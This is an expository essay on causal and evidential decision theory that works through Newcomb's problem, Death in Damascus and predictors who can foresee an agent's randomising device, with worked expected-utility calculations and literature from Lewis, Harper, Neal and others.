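# Causal decision theory and a predictor who knows how the agent randomises

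## The choice, the prediction and two expected utilities

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should judge an act by what it would bring about, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. Under its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent should judge an act by the outcomes one should expect on learning that the agent does it. The two views nearly always agree in everyday choices. They differ when someone has predicted the choice and arranged the outcomes to match, because the act is then evidence of what the predictor did but not a cause of it. Philosophers have argued over such cases since the late 1960s, mostly assuming that the agent picks one of a few acts without randomising. But an agent can also choose by tossing a coin, and a good predictor may have foreseen the toss, or even known how the coin would land.

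Both theories tell the agent to maximise expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome of an act by its probability and adding up the products. The difficulty is choosing the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass the exam or fail it, and concludes that he should not study. He has forgotten that studying makes passing more likely. The obvious fix is to weight each outcome by its conditional probability, meaning its probability supposing he does the act. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* works through the example of a student who has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. With Schwarz's utilities, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has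 one of −0.6, so she should study.

The repair works here because studying helps cause a pass. A conditional probability can be just as high when the act does not help cause the outcome. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco gives the example of a Rolex. Learning that you own one is good evidence that you are rich, since mostly rich people buy them, but buying one makes you poorer.

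### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in which the two theories disagree, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. He may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she forecast that he would take only that box, or left it empty if she forecast that he would take both. She is right 99% of the time, and the agent knows all of this.

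| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The 99% figure has to hold for each act separately. Fusco's definition of a good predictor requires the agent to have the same high confidence that the predictor foresaw his act, whichever act he supposes himself to do. A good overall record would not be enough. Robert Stalnaker, whom she quotes, recalled that when he first met the problem he saw no puzzle in a predictor who is right 90% of the time, since almost everyone will take both boxes and the predictor can simply predict that they all will. That predictor would be wrong about every one-boxer, so taking one box would be no sign of a full box.

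Let utility equal dollars, and write V(A) for the evidential expected utility of an act A. If the agent takes one box, there is a 99% probability that she foresaw it and filled the opaque box:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

If he takes both, there is a 1% probability that she got him wrong and the million is there:

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

EDT therefore recommends taking one box, by a wide margin. It would do so even if the predictor were much less accurate, because with these prizes V is higher for one box whenever her accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

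CDT starts from the fact that the million is already in the box or already absent. Write q for the agent's credence (his own degree of belief) that the opaque box is full, and U(A) for the causal expected utility of A:

U(one box) = q × 1,000,000

U(two boxes) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

The expected utility of taking both boxes is exactly 1,000 higher than that of taking one, whatever q is, so the agent doesn't need an opinion about how good the predictor is.

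There is still no consensus on who is right. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Two-boxers reply that the first group had better options to begin with, because they were choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while the second group were choosing between nothing and $1,000. Schwarz's chapter adds a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. She will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty. The agent knows this without asking her, and two-boxers think he should follow her advice.

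### Dependency hypotheses

The sums for Newcomb's problem treated "the box is full" and "the box is empty" as the possibilities to weigh. The student's error shows that not every pair of possibilities will do, since "I will pass" and "I will fail" led him astray. David Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981), gave the causal theory a form that says which possibilities are the right ones. He called them dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis, K for short, is a full statement of the ways in which the agent's present act does, and does not, make a causal difference to what matters to him. The two expected utilities are then

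V(A) = Σ P(K given A) × u(A,K)

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A,K)

where the sum runs over all the dependency hypotheses and u(A,K) is the utility of doing A if K is true. In Newcomb's problem there are two that matter. According to one, the agent would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both. According to the other, he would get nothing by taking one and $1,000 by taking both.

The formulas differ only in the weights. U uses the unconditional P(K) because the act cannot change which K is true. Everything the act can influence is already included in K, and so in u(A,K). Any remaining correlation between A and K is only evidence, which is irrelevant in a theory that evaluates acts by what they bring about. U still counts the effect of studying on the student's chance of passing. Suppose she is sure of the dependency hypothesis that her chance of passing would be 90% if she studied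 and 20% if she did not. She gives this hypothesis probability 1 whatever she does, so U is 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, as before. Passing itself is not a dependency hypothesis, because studying affects it.

The dependency hypothesis includes chances so that the theory can handle acts whose outcomes depend on a coin toss. Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the earliest versions of the theory assumed there is always a fact about which outcome each act would produce. But if a bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads, there may be no fact about how the coin would land if the agent took the bet. In that case, "he would lose $99" and "he would lose $100" are both false and get probability zero, so the bet scores zero, the same as declining. Lewis's dependency hypotheses avoid this by stating what the chances would be. If the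 agent took the bet, the chance of heads would be one half, so u(bet,K) is the average of the two results, or −99.50 in dollars.

P(K) is unconditional, but it isn't cut off from what the agent expects to do. While he deliberates he may have an act credence, meaning his own probability that he will perform a given act. Since he trusts the predictor, his opinion about his act shapes his opinion about her forecast. If p is his credence that he will take one box, then

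q = 0.99 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p)

Fusco describes the change with Richard Jeffrey's rule for revising beliefs. When something shifts the agent's credences in his acts without making him certain of any of them, he keeps the conditional probabilities of the forecasts given the acts and recalculates everything else. He therefore trusts the predictor as much as before, and q changes with p.

| Credence in taking one box | q | U(one box) | U(two boxes) |
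|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 990,000 | 991,000 |

As an agent becomes more confident that he will take both boxes, he becomes less confident that the million is there. This changes his estimate of what is in the box, but not its contents. The gap between the acts stays at 1,000, so CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem does not depend on act credences. The top and bottom rows also show that U and V are equal for an act the agent is certain he will do, because supposing that he does it adds nothing to what he believes. Both are 11,000 for two boxes in the top row and 990,000 for one box in the bottom row.

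### Death in Damascus

In *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*, Harper (2022) returns to a predictor case that he and Allan Gibbard published in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for him tomorrow. The man can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book, compiled weeks ago from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies if and only if the book names the city he will be in. The man knows this, and he knows that nothing he does now will change the entry.

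| | Book says Damascus | Book says Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

Survival is worth 10 here, death is worth 0, and the journey is free. The two columns are the two dependency hypotheses. Neither city is better in both, so the argument that settled Newcomb's problem for CDT has no grip, and the advice depends on how likely the man thinks each entry is. Treat Death's predictions as practically certain to be right. The man's credence that the book says Aleppo is then the same as his credence that he will go there, which gives

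U(Aleppo) ≈ 10 × (1 − P(Aleppo))

U(Damascus) ≈ 10 × (1 − P(Damascus))

Fusco gives him an initial credence of 0.6 that Damascus is in the book. Aleppo is then worth 6 to him and Damascus 4, so he sets out for Aleppo. As he rides, he grows more confident that he will end up there, and therefore that Aleppo is in the book. By the time his credence in going to Aleppo reaches 0.8, Aleppo is worth 2 and Damascus 8. If he had turned round, the same thing would have happened in reverse. Each city is worth less to him the more confident he is that he will choose it, and the two are equal, at 5 each, only when he thinks he is equally likely to go to either.

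The effect persists when the story is asymmetric. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) value the agent's life at $1,000 and charge her $1 to flee to Aleppo. If she begins 90% confident that she will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. They also note that she cannot settle the matter by being certain of her choice beforehand. If she is certain that she will flee, either she is wrong about what she will do or she is about to choose the option that her certainty makes worse.

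Under EDT, the man is indifferent between the two cities. Given that he goes to Aleppo, the book almost certainly lists Aleppo, and given that he stays, it almost certainly lists Damascus, so V is close to zero for both.

### Handing the choice to a coin

Harper gives the man a coin, which lets him commit to riding to Aleppo if it lands heads and staying in Damascus if it lands tails. This is a mixed act because he leaves the choice to a random device with fixed probabilities. Riding to Aleppo and staying in Damascus are pure acts. The device could also be a number generator or an unreasoned tie-break, as long as he lets it settle the choice, and the probabilities need not be equal.

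Lewis's account of an agent's options, quoted in Schwarz's *What are our options?*, allows for such an act. It defines the options as the most specific propositions that the agent can make true at will. The man can make it true at will that he tosses the coin, but not that he tosses it and it lands heads. Schwarz objects to the wording because someone who can raise his hand at will can, by raising it, also make true the conjunction that he raises it and Caesar crossed the Rubicon. A similar objection would apply to a coin that is in fact going to land heads. Lewis's intended distinction still seems sound in this case, because the man controls whether he tosses the coin but not how it lands.

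A mixed act is easy to confuse with being undecided. A man with a credence of one half in each city has not chosen anything yet, and he may still end up choosing Aleppo outright. A man who tosses a fair coin has chosen, and what he has chosen is the toss. The two states do share some arithmetic. Fusco points out that if one averages the causal expected utilities of the pure acts, weighted by the agent's act credences, the result is also the causal expected utility of a mixed act with those same probabilities. For a device that picks Aleppo with probability w,

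U(mixed act) = w × U(Aleppo) + (1 − w) × U(Damascus)

With the opening figures of 6 and 4, a fair coin has a causal expected utility of 5. An average of two numbers is never higher than the larger of them, so the coin cannot beat the better city on this measure. It is far more attractive under EDT. If the coin is as likely to miss the city in the book as to match it, the man who tosses it has an even chance of living, so V is 5 for the coin and near zero for each pure act. Arif Ahmed's objection that a follower of CDT would refuse to pay even a tiny price for such a coin relies on this difference. Harper sees a further merit in the coin, that it is ratifiable (no alternative has a higher causal expected utility on the supposition that he has chosen it).

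All these calculations assume that the entry in the book is uncorrelated with how the coin lands. The original story doesn't guarantee this, because Death predicts where the man will be, and a man who tosses a coin still ends up in one city or the other. Soares and Levinstein consider a Death who knows how the coin will land, in which case the man who tosses dies as surely as the man who simply picks. Newcomb's problem also needs a rule for random choices, since the table above covers only predictions of one box and of two. In the original 1969 version, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if she foresees that the agent will deliberately choose at random, for instance by tossing a coin. If the agent thinks the predictor may have foreseen a mixed act, U and V may assign that act different values, because V weights the dependency hypotheses by their probabilities conditional on his tossing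 the coin, while U uses their unconditional probabilities while he is still deciding.

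## What a predictor can know about a random choice

How much U and V differ for a mixed act depends on how much of the act the predictor foresaw. Suppose the man in Damascus uses a spinner that sends him to Aleppo with probability 0.7 and keeps him in Damascus with probability 0.3. Death might foresee only that the man will let some random device choose. He might also foresee the weights, 0.7 and 0.3. Or he might foresee the result, that the spinner will stop at Aleppo.

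If Death foresees only the toss, he has no reason to write down one city rather than the other. If he is equally likely to write either, the man has an even chance of living. If Death foresees the weights, he will write down Aleppo, because the man is more likely to end up there. The man then lives only if the spinner keeps him in Damascus, so his chance of living falls to 0.3. If Death foresees the result, the man dies. Death can also foresee the result without foreseeing the toss, because he may know where the man will be tomorrow but not whether the man used a spinner or chose the city without one.

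*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between learning a player's probabilities and learning the player's choice. In its example, Alice can pay to analyse a robot that will play for her opponent, Bob. In "mixed-strategy simulation" she learns the probabilities with which the robot will choose. In "pure-strategy simulation" she learns the choice itself, which requires predicting the robot's source of randomness. If the game is rock-paper-scissors and the robot plays each move with probability 1/3, knowing the probabilities doesn't help Alice, but knowing the choice lets her win every time. Bob could instead pick at random among three robots that can each play only one move. Either kind of simulation would then reveal the move, because the random step is over before Alice looks. The man in Damascus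 would be just as predictable if he had tossed his coin before Death filled in the appointment book.

Weights are more useful to a predictor when they are unequal. In another of their examples, Alice can lend Bob money. She gains 20 if his robot cooperates, loses 100 if it steals the money, and gets 0 if she walks away. If she knows only the weights, she should lend whenever the robot's probability of cooperating is above 100/120, or about 83%. She will therefore still lend if Bob sends a robot that steals almost one time in six. If she could foresee the result, she would walk away whenever the robot was going to steal.

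Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, assumes that Death can predict which mixed act the man chooses, and so its probabilities, but not how the randomising device comes out. If survival is worth 10 and the man stays in Damascus with probability 0.6, he should expect Death to be there, so his mixed act is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. Tossing a fair coin is worth 5 wherever Death goes. Knowing the probabilities helps Death against every mixed act except the fair coin toss.

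Harper's assumption covers internal chance devices as well as external ones. Suppose the man wavers between the cities and gets stuck with a credence of one half in each. Harper argues that if the man's reasoning is effective in forming his intentions, he has reasoned himself into being a chance device. If something then forces him to choose, or he chooses on a whim, the objective chance that he stays is one half. His reasoning must be effective because a man can have a credence of one half even when his brain is already in a state that will send him to Aleppo.

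### Devices that a predictor can and cannot read

Harper gets his restriction on Death by assuming it. Whether a real predictor would face the same restriction depends on the device.

The best case for a device whose output nobody can predict comes from quantum physics. Scott Aaronson discusses it in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay on free will and prediction. Physicists can prepare pairs of particles and measure them far apart, and the results show correlations that violate an inequality John Bell derived in the 1960s. Unless the particles communicate faster than light, nothing can have fixed the results of all the possible measurements in advance. Engineers can use this effect to generate bits that must be close to uniformly random if they pass certain statistical tests. The remaining loophole is that the particles might somehow be coordinated with the measuring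 devices and the experimenters' brains. The prominent physicist Gerard 't Hooft takes this possibility seriously, but Aaronson thinks it makes determinism empty, because determinism would then be compatible with any possible discovery.

For decision theory, predictability matters more than determinism. Bohmian mechanics is a deterministic account of quantum physics, but Aaronson points out that its determinism has no consequences for prediction, so it would not help Death predict a quantum coin. His essay also counts a system as predictable if an outside observer could calculate well-calibrated probabilities for its behaviour, so that about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely do happen. A quantum coin is perfectly predictable in this sense, since everyone knows that each side has a probability of one half. "A predictor who can predict anything predictable" may therefore foresee only the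 probabilities.

Other devices seem just as random to the person using them but are easier to predict. A typical random number generator is a program that computes its output from a starting number, called the seed, so anyone with the program and the seed can compute the output beforehand. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives the example of a participant in Newcomb's problem who takes one box if the digits of his phone number add up to an even number and both boxes if they add up to an odd one. Hardly anyone knows which it is before doing the sum. If his number is 555 0142, the digits add up to 22 and he takes one box. His credence was one half until he did the addition, but the answer was fixed when the phone company assigned him the number years ago.

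| Device | What settles the result | What a predictor needs to foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum coin | Nothing before the measurement | No earlier information is enough |
| Metal coin | The throw, the air and the landing | A simulation of the man and the room that includes the throw |
| Number generator | The program and the seed | A copy of both |
| Digit sum | The phone number and the rule | The number, and the knowledge that he will use this rule |
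| Unreasoned tie-break | A rule, a habit or a chance event in the brain | Access to whichever of these it is |

For the last row, much depends on who is choosing. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each and has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can run the code in advance and see which box it buys, however the program reasons. A defender of CDT might object that nobody can predict a follower of CDT well enough to set this up, but would then have to say that no such program can follow CDT, which Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory. They add that a predictor could in principle make an atom-by-atom copy of any physical agent that chooses deterministically, and so foresee its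 choice.

A tie-break can also be a plain rule, as in their example of an agent who chooses in alphabetical order when he is indifferent. If he were indifferent between Aleppo and Damascus, he would always go to Aleppo, and Death would need to know only the rule to predict this. A program that takes its random bits from a quantum source is much harder to predict, because a predictor who reads its source code learns only the weights.

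Humans fall somewhere in between. Rock-paper-scissors players benefit from being unpredictable, yet most of them follow patterns. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost, which is about 62% of the rounds that were not ties. So a predictor can do better than the supposed weights allow but still be far from certain. Even a small advantage can make the seller money. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box she expects the buyer to leave. A buyer who thinks a box has an even chance of being full values it at $1.05 and pays the dollar. The box he buys is full only 45% of the time, so it is worth about $0.95.

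### What "80% accurate" means to someone who randomises

A randomising device with an unforeseeable outcome also limits a predictor's accuracy. If the agent takes one box with probability w, a predictor who knows only w does best to predict the more likely act, and she is right with probability w or 1 − w, whichever is larger. If the agent tosses a fair coin, she is right half the time. A predictor who is always right about everyone else can still be right 99% of the time overall, but only if at most 2% of the people she meets toss fair coins. Her overall record gives a coin-tosser no reason to think that she has a 99% chance of being right about him.

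Neal shows that randomising can also undermine a predictor's accuracy in a less obvious way. He distinguishes what an outside observer should believe about the predictor from what a participant should believe. Write R for her accuracy. His condition (i) is about the observer, and requires her to be right with probability R both about people who take one box and about people who take two. His condition (k) is about the participant. It requires that nothing the participant knows while deliberating should change his probability that the prediction is correct, given either act:

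P(correct given one box and B) = P(correct given two boxes and B) = R

B is everything the agent knows that might be relevant, including how his own deliberation is going. The evidential calculation for Newcomb's problem relied on this condition when it used 99% for both acts.

Neal then supposes that every participant randomises with a device whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee. Half of them take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can always tell which group a participant is in, and she predicts one box for the first group and two for the second. Among 100 participants, the expected numbers are as follows.

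| | Take one box | Take two boxes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 who one-box with probability 0.8 | 40 | 10 | One box |
| 50 who one-box with probability 0.2 | 10 | 40 | Two boxes |

She is right about 40 of the 50 who take one box and 40 of the 50 who take two, or 80 of the 100 in total. Condition (i) therefore holds with R = 0.8, and an observer who checked her record would find nothing odd.

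A participant who has settled on a probability of 0.8 knows more than the observer. He can deduce that she predicted one box for him. If his device tells him to take one box, her prediction is certainly correct, and if it tells him to take both, it is certainly wrong. Given his acts, the probabilities are 1 and 0 where condition (k) requires 0.8 for each. They still average out to the right figure, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Neal therefore suggests a weaker condition, (k′), for cases with unpredictable randomisation. It requires only that

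P(correct given B) = R

where B now includes any decision the participant has made to randomise. His chance of having been predicted correctly remains 80%, but it no longer tells him how likely the opaque box is to be full if he does one thing or the other.

Under condition (k), with R = 0.8, V is 800,000 for one box and 201,000 for two. For the participant who knows his weights, V is 1,000,000 for one box and 1,001,000 for two, since the million is there either way. EDT therefore ranks taking both boxes above taking one, as CDT does in both cases. The predictor is as skilful as before, and she foresaw his weights well enough to put him in the right group. But once he knows them too, he learns nothing more about the box from the result of his toss.

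An evidential reasoner can also gain by mixing. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box for anyone more likely than not to take only that box. Someone who is certain to take only that box gets $1,000,000. Someone who does so with probability 0.8 gets the same million plus a 0.2 chance of another $1,000, for an expected total of $1,000,200. Nozick's rule against deliberate randomising was presumably meant to stop this sort of manoeuvre. Neal mentions a different rule, due to Aaronson, under which a predictor who foresees that the agent will take one box with probability p fills the opaque box with probability p. V is then 1,000,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p), which is highest when p = 1. U treats the chance that the box is full as fixed, so it is highest when p = 0, and the two theories disagree as before.

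Under Aaronson's rule, the predictor's accuracy can be as low as one half. This happens when p is one half, because the contents of the box and the agent's choice are then like two independent coin tosses, which match half the time. Neal notes that one could instead count a prediction that the agent will take one box as correct whenever p is at least one half. By that standard, the predictor in his example is right about everyone, because her task is only to say which act is more likely. If her task is to predict the results, she is 80% accurate.

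### Foreseeing a whim but not a coin

Ahmed's objection to CDT needs an unusual predictor, one who can foresee the agent's choices but not the outcome of a coin toss. In his story, a merchant offers to sell the man in Damascus a coin toss. In Lu's retelling in *On Dicing with Death*, the merchant admits that Death will have foreseen whether the man accepts, but says that the coin is indeterministic and that even Death cannot predict how it lands. If the man refuses the coin and chooses a city himself, Death has very probably foreseen which one. Harper's Death, by contrast, cannot foresee the outcome of an internal device either.

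Lu challenges the combination by asking how a follower of CDT would reach a decision. The man's credences about what he will do settle at one half for each city, where the two are equally good, and at zero for the coin, which costs a fee. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, holds that the man may then pick a city arbitrarily, in a way that doesn't reflect his reasons. The man can't know in advance which city he will pick, because the two would then no longer be equally good. Lu asks how Death could have predicted the pick if the man himself can't know it.

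Lu considers two explanations of how Death could predict the man's choice. Under the Regression Hypothesis, Death uses unlimited computing power to fit statistical models to detailed records of the man's past. Lu objects that the meeting with Death is unlike anything in the records. Even if the man has gone to Aleppo every Monday of his life, hearing on Sunday that Death is looking for him changes the situation completely. Under the Simulation Hypothesis, Death also knows the man's beliefs and desires, so he can simulate the man's deliberation. Lu accepts that this would explain a successful prediction in Newcomb's problem, where the reasoning ends in a definite choice. But in Damascus it ends in a tie, and Lu argues that Death could not learn which city the man will choose even from a perfect simulation. Lu concludes that there is strong reason to suspect the story is not a genuine decision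 problem.

The argument against simulation moves too quickly from what the man can know to what Death can know. A tie-break that seems random to the man may still have a cause that someone else can discover. With the phone number, for example, the man has a credence of one half in each result, but anyone who has his number and his rule can work out the answer. If Death simulates the mechanism that breaks the tie as well as the reasoning that leads up to it, the simulation will pick a city. With the deterministic program, the seller gets the tie-break as part of the source code.

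*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* argues that limits on predicting oneself do not stop one agent from predicting another. Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict him, provided she can get the information, and she can prove it afterwards by opening a sealed envelope containing her prediction. She must not tell him beforehand, because he could then do something else. Death, likewise, can rely on reading the man's tie-breaking mechanism only while the man does not know what it will do. If he learned that it would send him to Aleppo, he would no longer be indifferent and would not use it.

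The Regression Hypothesis can also be partly defended. A man may meet Death only once, but he has chosen between options that seemed equally good before, and his habits in those cases may carry over. The rock-paper-scissors program similarly predicts its human opponents from their past moves and data from other players. But it wins only 62% of decided rounds, far below the near-certainty that the story requires.

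Ahmed's story is therefore coherent if the man's tie-break has a readable cause and the merchant's coin is a quantum device. It is harder to say whether the story could be true of a human being. Neal notes that the laws of quantum physics forbid a perfect copy of a person, though not of a program on an ordinary digital computer. It is an open empirical question whether a coarser copy would reproduce the person's choice. Neal guesses that a simulation could come close to the original, but that for some people it would have a significant chance of choosing differently, since a decision can depend on which memory happens to surface or on whether a pencil lead breaks. Such small differences could tip a tie-break between two equally attractive cities. If a quantum event in the man's brain can also tip it, his whim is as unreadable as the merchant's coin, and Death can know only the weights in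 both cases, as Harper assumed.

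## Does choosing at random cause the predictor to foresee it?

A man in Newcomb's problem lets a fair coin decide between one box and two. The coin selects one box, and he finds it empty. The predictor had foreseen that he would choose at random, so under Nozick's rule she had left out the million. The man may well blame the coin:

1. I tossed a coin, and she had foreseen it.
2. If I had not tossed a coin, she would not have foreseen a toss.
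3. So my tossing the coin made her foresee it.

If this argument is sound, a follower of CDT must count the lost million as a cost of tossing. He must also count it as a cost of taking both boxes, because the argument works just as well with "took both boxes" in place of "tossed a coin". CDT would then recommend taking one box.

Premise 1 is only a report of what happened. Premise 2 sounds right, since a predictor who is right 99% of the time would very probably have foreseen whatever the agent did instead. The step to the conclusion assumes that if one thing would not have happened without another, the second caused the first. But someone could also say that there would have been no storm if the barometer had not fallen this morning, and the barometer did not cause the storm.

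### Two readings of "if I had not tossed"

Premise 2 sounds right because of reasoning that goes from the act back to its causes, and then forward to the prediction. If the man had not tossed a coin, he would probably have been a more decisive person when the predictor examined him, and she would have made a different forecast. Philosophers call a conditional that relies on this reasoning a backtracking conditional. To avoid backtracking, one keeps the past as it was, changes only the act, and asks what would have followed.

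Gallow points out that many people can hear both readings of the conditional as true. Suppose a man facing a perfect predictor took both boxes and left with $1,000. If he had taken only one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and he would be a millionaire. But it also seems true that if he had taken only one box, that box would still have been empty and he would have left with nothing. CDT requires the second reading, which holds fixed everything except the choice and whatever the choice influences.

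The man's argument therefore depends on switching between the two readings of premise 2. If he backtracks, the premise is true, but it means only that the toss and the forecast are correlated, as the barometer and the storm are. If he doesn't backtrack, the premise would support his conclusion, but it is false. She made her forecast before he tossed the coin, so it would have been the same if he had kept the coin in his pocket.

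Robert Stalnaker used non-backtracking conditionals in an early form of causal decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in a 1972 letter to Lewis he suggested replacing the probability of a state given an act with the probability that the state would obtain if the agent did the act. Since the toss does not affect the box, the probability that the box would be empty if the agent tossed is the probability that it is empty. Brian Skyrms distrusted ordinary conditionals because they are ambiguous, so he described dependency hypotheses directly, as the factors outside the agent's influence. The forecast is one of those factors however one interprets the conditionals.

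The word "made" in the conclusion is ambiguous too. Gallow discusses a window that someone else's rock is about to break. If you throw your own rock, it will deflect the other one and break the window instead. Your throw would cause the window to break, but you have no control over whether it breaks. CDT is about control, and the man could not have affected her forecast by tossing the coin or not tossing it.

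If the laws of nature are deterministic, it is harder to say what would have stayed the same if the man had not tossed, because the laws and the state of the early universe together settled that he would. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, explains that standard theories of conditionals then imply one of two odd results. If he had not tossed, either the early universe would have been different or something would have violated a law. A violation just before the toss would not change the forecast, but a different early universe might, and premise 2 could then be true after all. Gallow proposes a theory that avoids both results. Without such a theory, a follower of CDT has to accept the violation or explain why a different past would not have included a different forecast.

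### What links the toss to the forecast

The man's character, habits and opinions, which exist before the predictor examines him, are a common cause of the toss and the forecast. They lead her to forecast a toss when she examines him, and lead him to make one when he deliberates. The toss is evidence of his character, and so of her forecast, but it does not cause the forecast.

Suppose that after the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, a stranger forces the man to toss a coin. If tossing caused her to foresee a toss, a forced toss would too. But if his character explains both her prediction and his choice to toss, a forced toss is no evidence of what she foresaw, and the box is as likely to be full as it was before the stranger arrived.

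The man may still have caused the forecast by something he did earlier. Suppose he resolves on Monday to toss a coin, the predictor examines him on Tuesday, and he tosses it on Wednesday. His resolution helped cause both the forecast and the toss, so on Monday CDT counts the likely loss of the million as a reason against making that resolution. By Wednesday the box is closed, and CDT treats its contents as fixed. Neal insists that participants get ample time to deliberate after the predictor has filled the boxes, because earlier deliberation might influence the predictor.

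Viger, Hoefer and Viger use the common cause to argue for one-boxing. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball has gone. They argue that a rational person's states of mind are coherent over time, and that this coherence links her choice with the prediction. They conclude that the standard argument for two-boxing is mistaken. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and end up with a different one. Even without his objection, a common cause explains why the choice is good evidence of the prediction, which two-boxers already accept, but it does not give the person choosing on Wednesday any control over what the predictor did on Tuesday.

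A strange enough record of correct predictions could still persuade a follower of CDT that the choice affects what is in the box. Leslie (1991) imagines facing the two boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as he can, and always finding a message from a "Professor Laplace" who had predicted his choice. If he chose by a rule such as the digits of a phone number, Laplace could have known the rule, and a common cause explains the record. But if he used a quantum coin, nothing earlier determined how it landed, and he should then suspect that the message and the money get into the box after he chooses. Similarly, a reader of Aaronson's 2005 blog post *Dude, it’s like you read my mind* thought it simpler to believe that Newcomb's predictor can change the contents afterwards than that she can simulate a whole person. If the choice does affect the contents in this way, CDT recommends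 taking one box.

### The sums under Nozick's rule

Under Nozick's rule, the predictor withholds the million from anyone it foresees will randomise. Neal thinks the rule is unmotivated, and compares it to withholding the million from anyone whose deliberation involves logarithms. But the rule makes the two readings of the man's argument easy to compare, because the toss has a different expected utility on each.

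Suppose the predictor foresees a toss 99% of the time, and when she misses one she takes the man for a one-boxer and fills the box. If the box is empty, a fair coin gives him nothing or $1,000, for an average of $500. If it is full, the coin gives him $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, for an average of $1,000,500. So

V(toss) = 0.99 × 500 + 0.01 × 1,000,500 = 10,500

If q is his credence that the box is full,

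U(toss) = (1 − q) × 500 + q × 1,000,500 = 1,000,000q + 500

V can be written in the same form, as 1,000,000 times the probability that the box is full given that the agent tosses, plus 500. V therefore also depends on what the predictor does when she fails to foresee a toss. If she mistook half of those tossers for two-boxers, the probability of a full box given a toss would be 0.005 and V would be 5,500.

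Now suppose that she decides whether to fill the box only after observing the man's choice. He has to write "one", "both" or "toss" on a card, which she reads through frosted glass. She misreads one card in a hundred, taking "one" for "both" and either of the others for "one". If he wrote "toss", he tosses his coin after she has made her decision and acted on it. Choosing to toss now affects the contents. The man is sure of a dependency hypothesis according to which the box would have a 1% chance of being full if he chose to toss, so U(toss) = 10,500.

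| | One box | Toss | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, in either version | 990,000 | 10,500 | 11,000 |
| U, if she forecasts the act | 1,000,000q | 1,000,000q + 500 | 1,000,000q + 1,000 |
| U, if she reads the card | 990,000 | 10,500 | 11,000 |

EDT recommends taking one box in both versions, and ranks the toss last, just below taking both boxes. CDT gives the same ranking when the predictor reads the card. When she forecasts the act, CDT ranks the toss above taking one box and below taking both, whatever q is. On average, the toss yields $500 more than taking one box, because half the time the man also gets the transparent box, and $500 less than taking both. Nozick's penalty does not change this ranking, because the predictor has either imposed it or not by the time the man chooses.

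### How the agent's expectations change q

The penalty does affect how much the man expects to get. In the forecast version, q depends on his act credences. Since the box is probably empty both for tossers and for people who take two boxes,

q = 0.99 × P(one box) + 0.01 × P(toss) + 0.01 × P(both boxes)

| What he expects to do | q | U(one box) | U(toss) | U(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly take one box | 0.99 | 990,000 | 990,500 | 991,000 |
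| Equally likely to take one box or toss | 0.50 | 500,000 | 500,500 | 501,000 |
| Equally likely to do any of the three | 0.337 | 336,667 | 337,167 | 337,667 |
| Certainly toss | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,500 | 11,000 |

Suppose a man starts out sure that he will take one box and gradually decides to toss. As he does, the value of tossing falls from $990,500 to $10,500, and the value of taking one box falls by the same amount. He may feel that he is throwing away a fortune, but in the bottom row, if he changed his mind and took one box after all, he would expect $10,000.

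U(toss) and V(toss) are equal in that row, as U and V were for the pure acts. Fusco's *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* discusses a general result behind this equality. If the man does toss, the conditional "if I tossed, the box would be empty" is true exactly when the box is empty, so its probability given that he tosses is the probability that the box is empty given that he tosses, which is 0.99. If he is equally likely to do any of the three acts, the conditional's probability before he decides is only about 0.66. Gibbard and Harper proved the result for conditionals about outcomes, and Fusco extends it to Lewis's version, where the conditionals are about chances.

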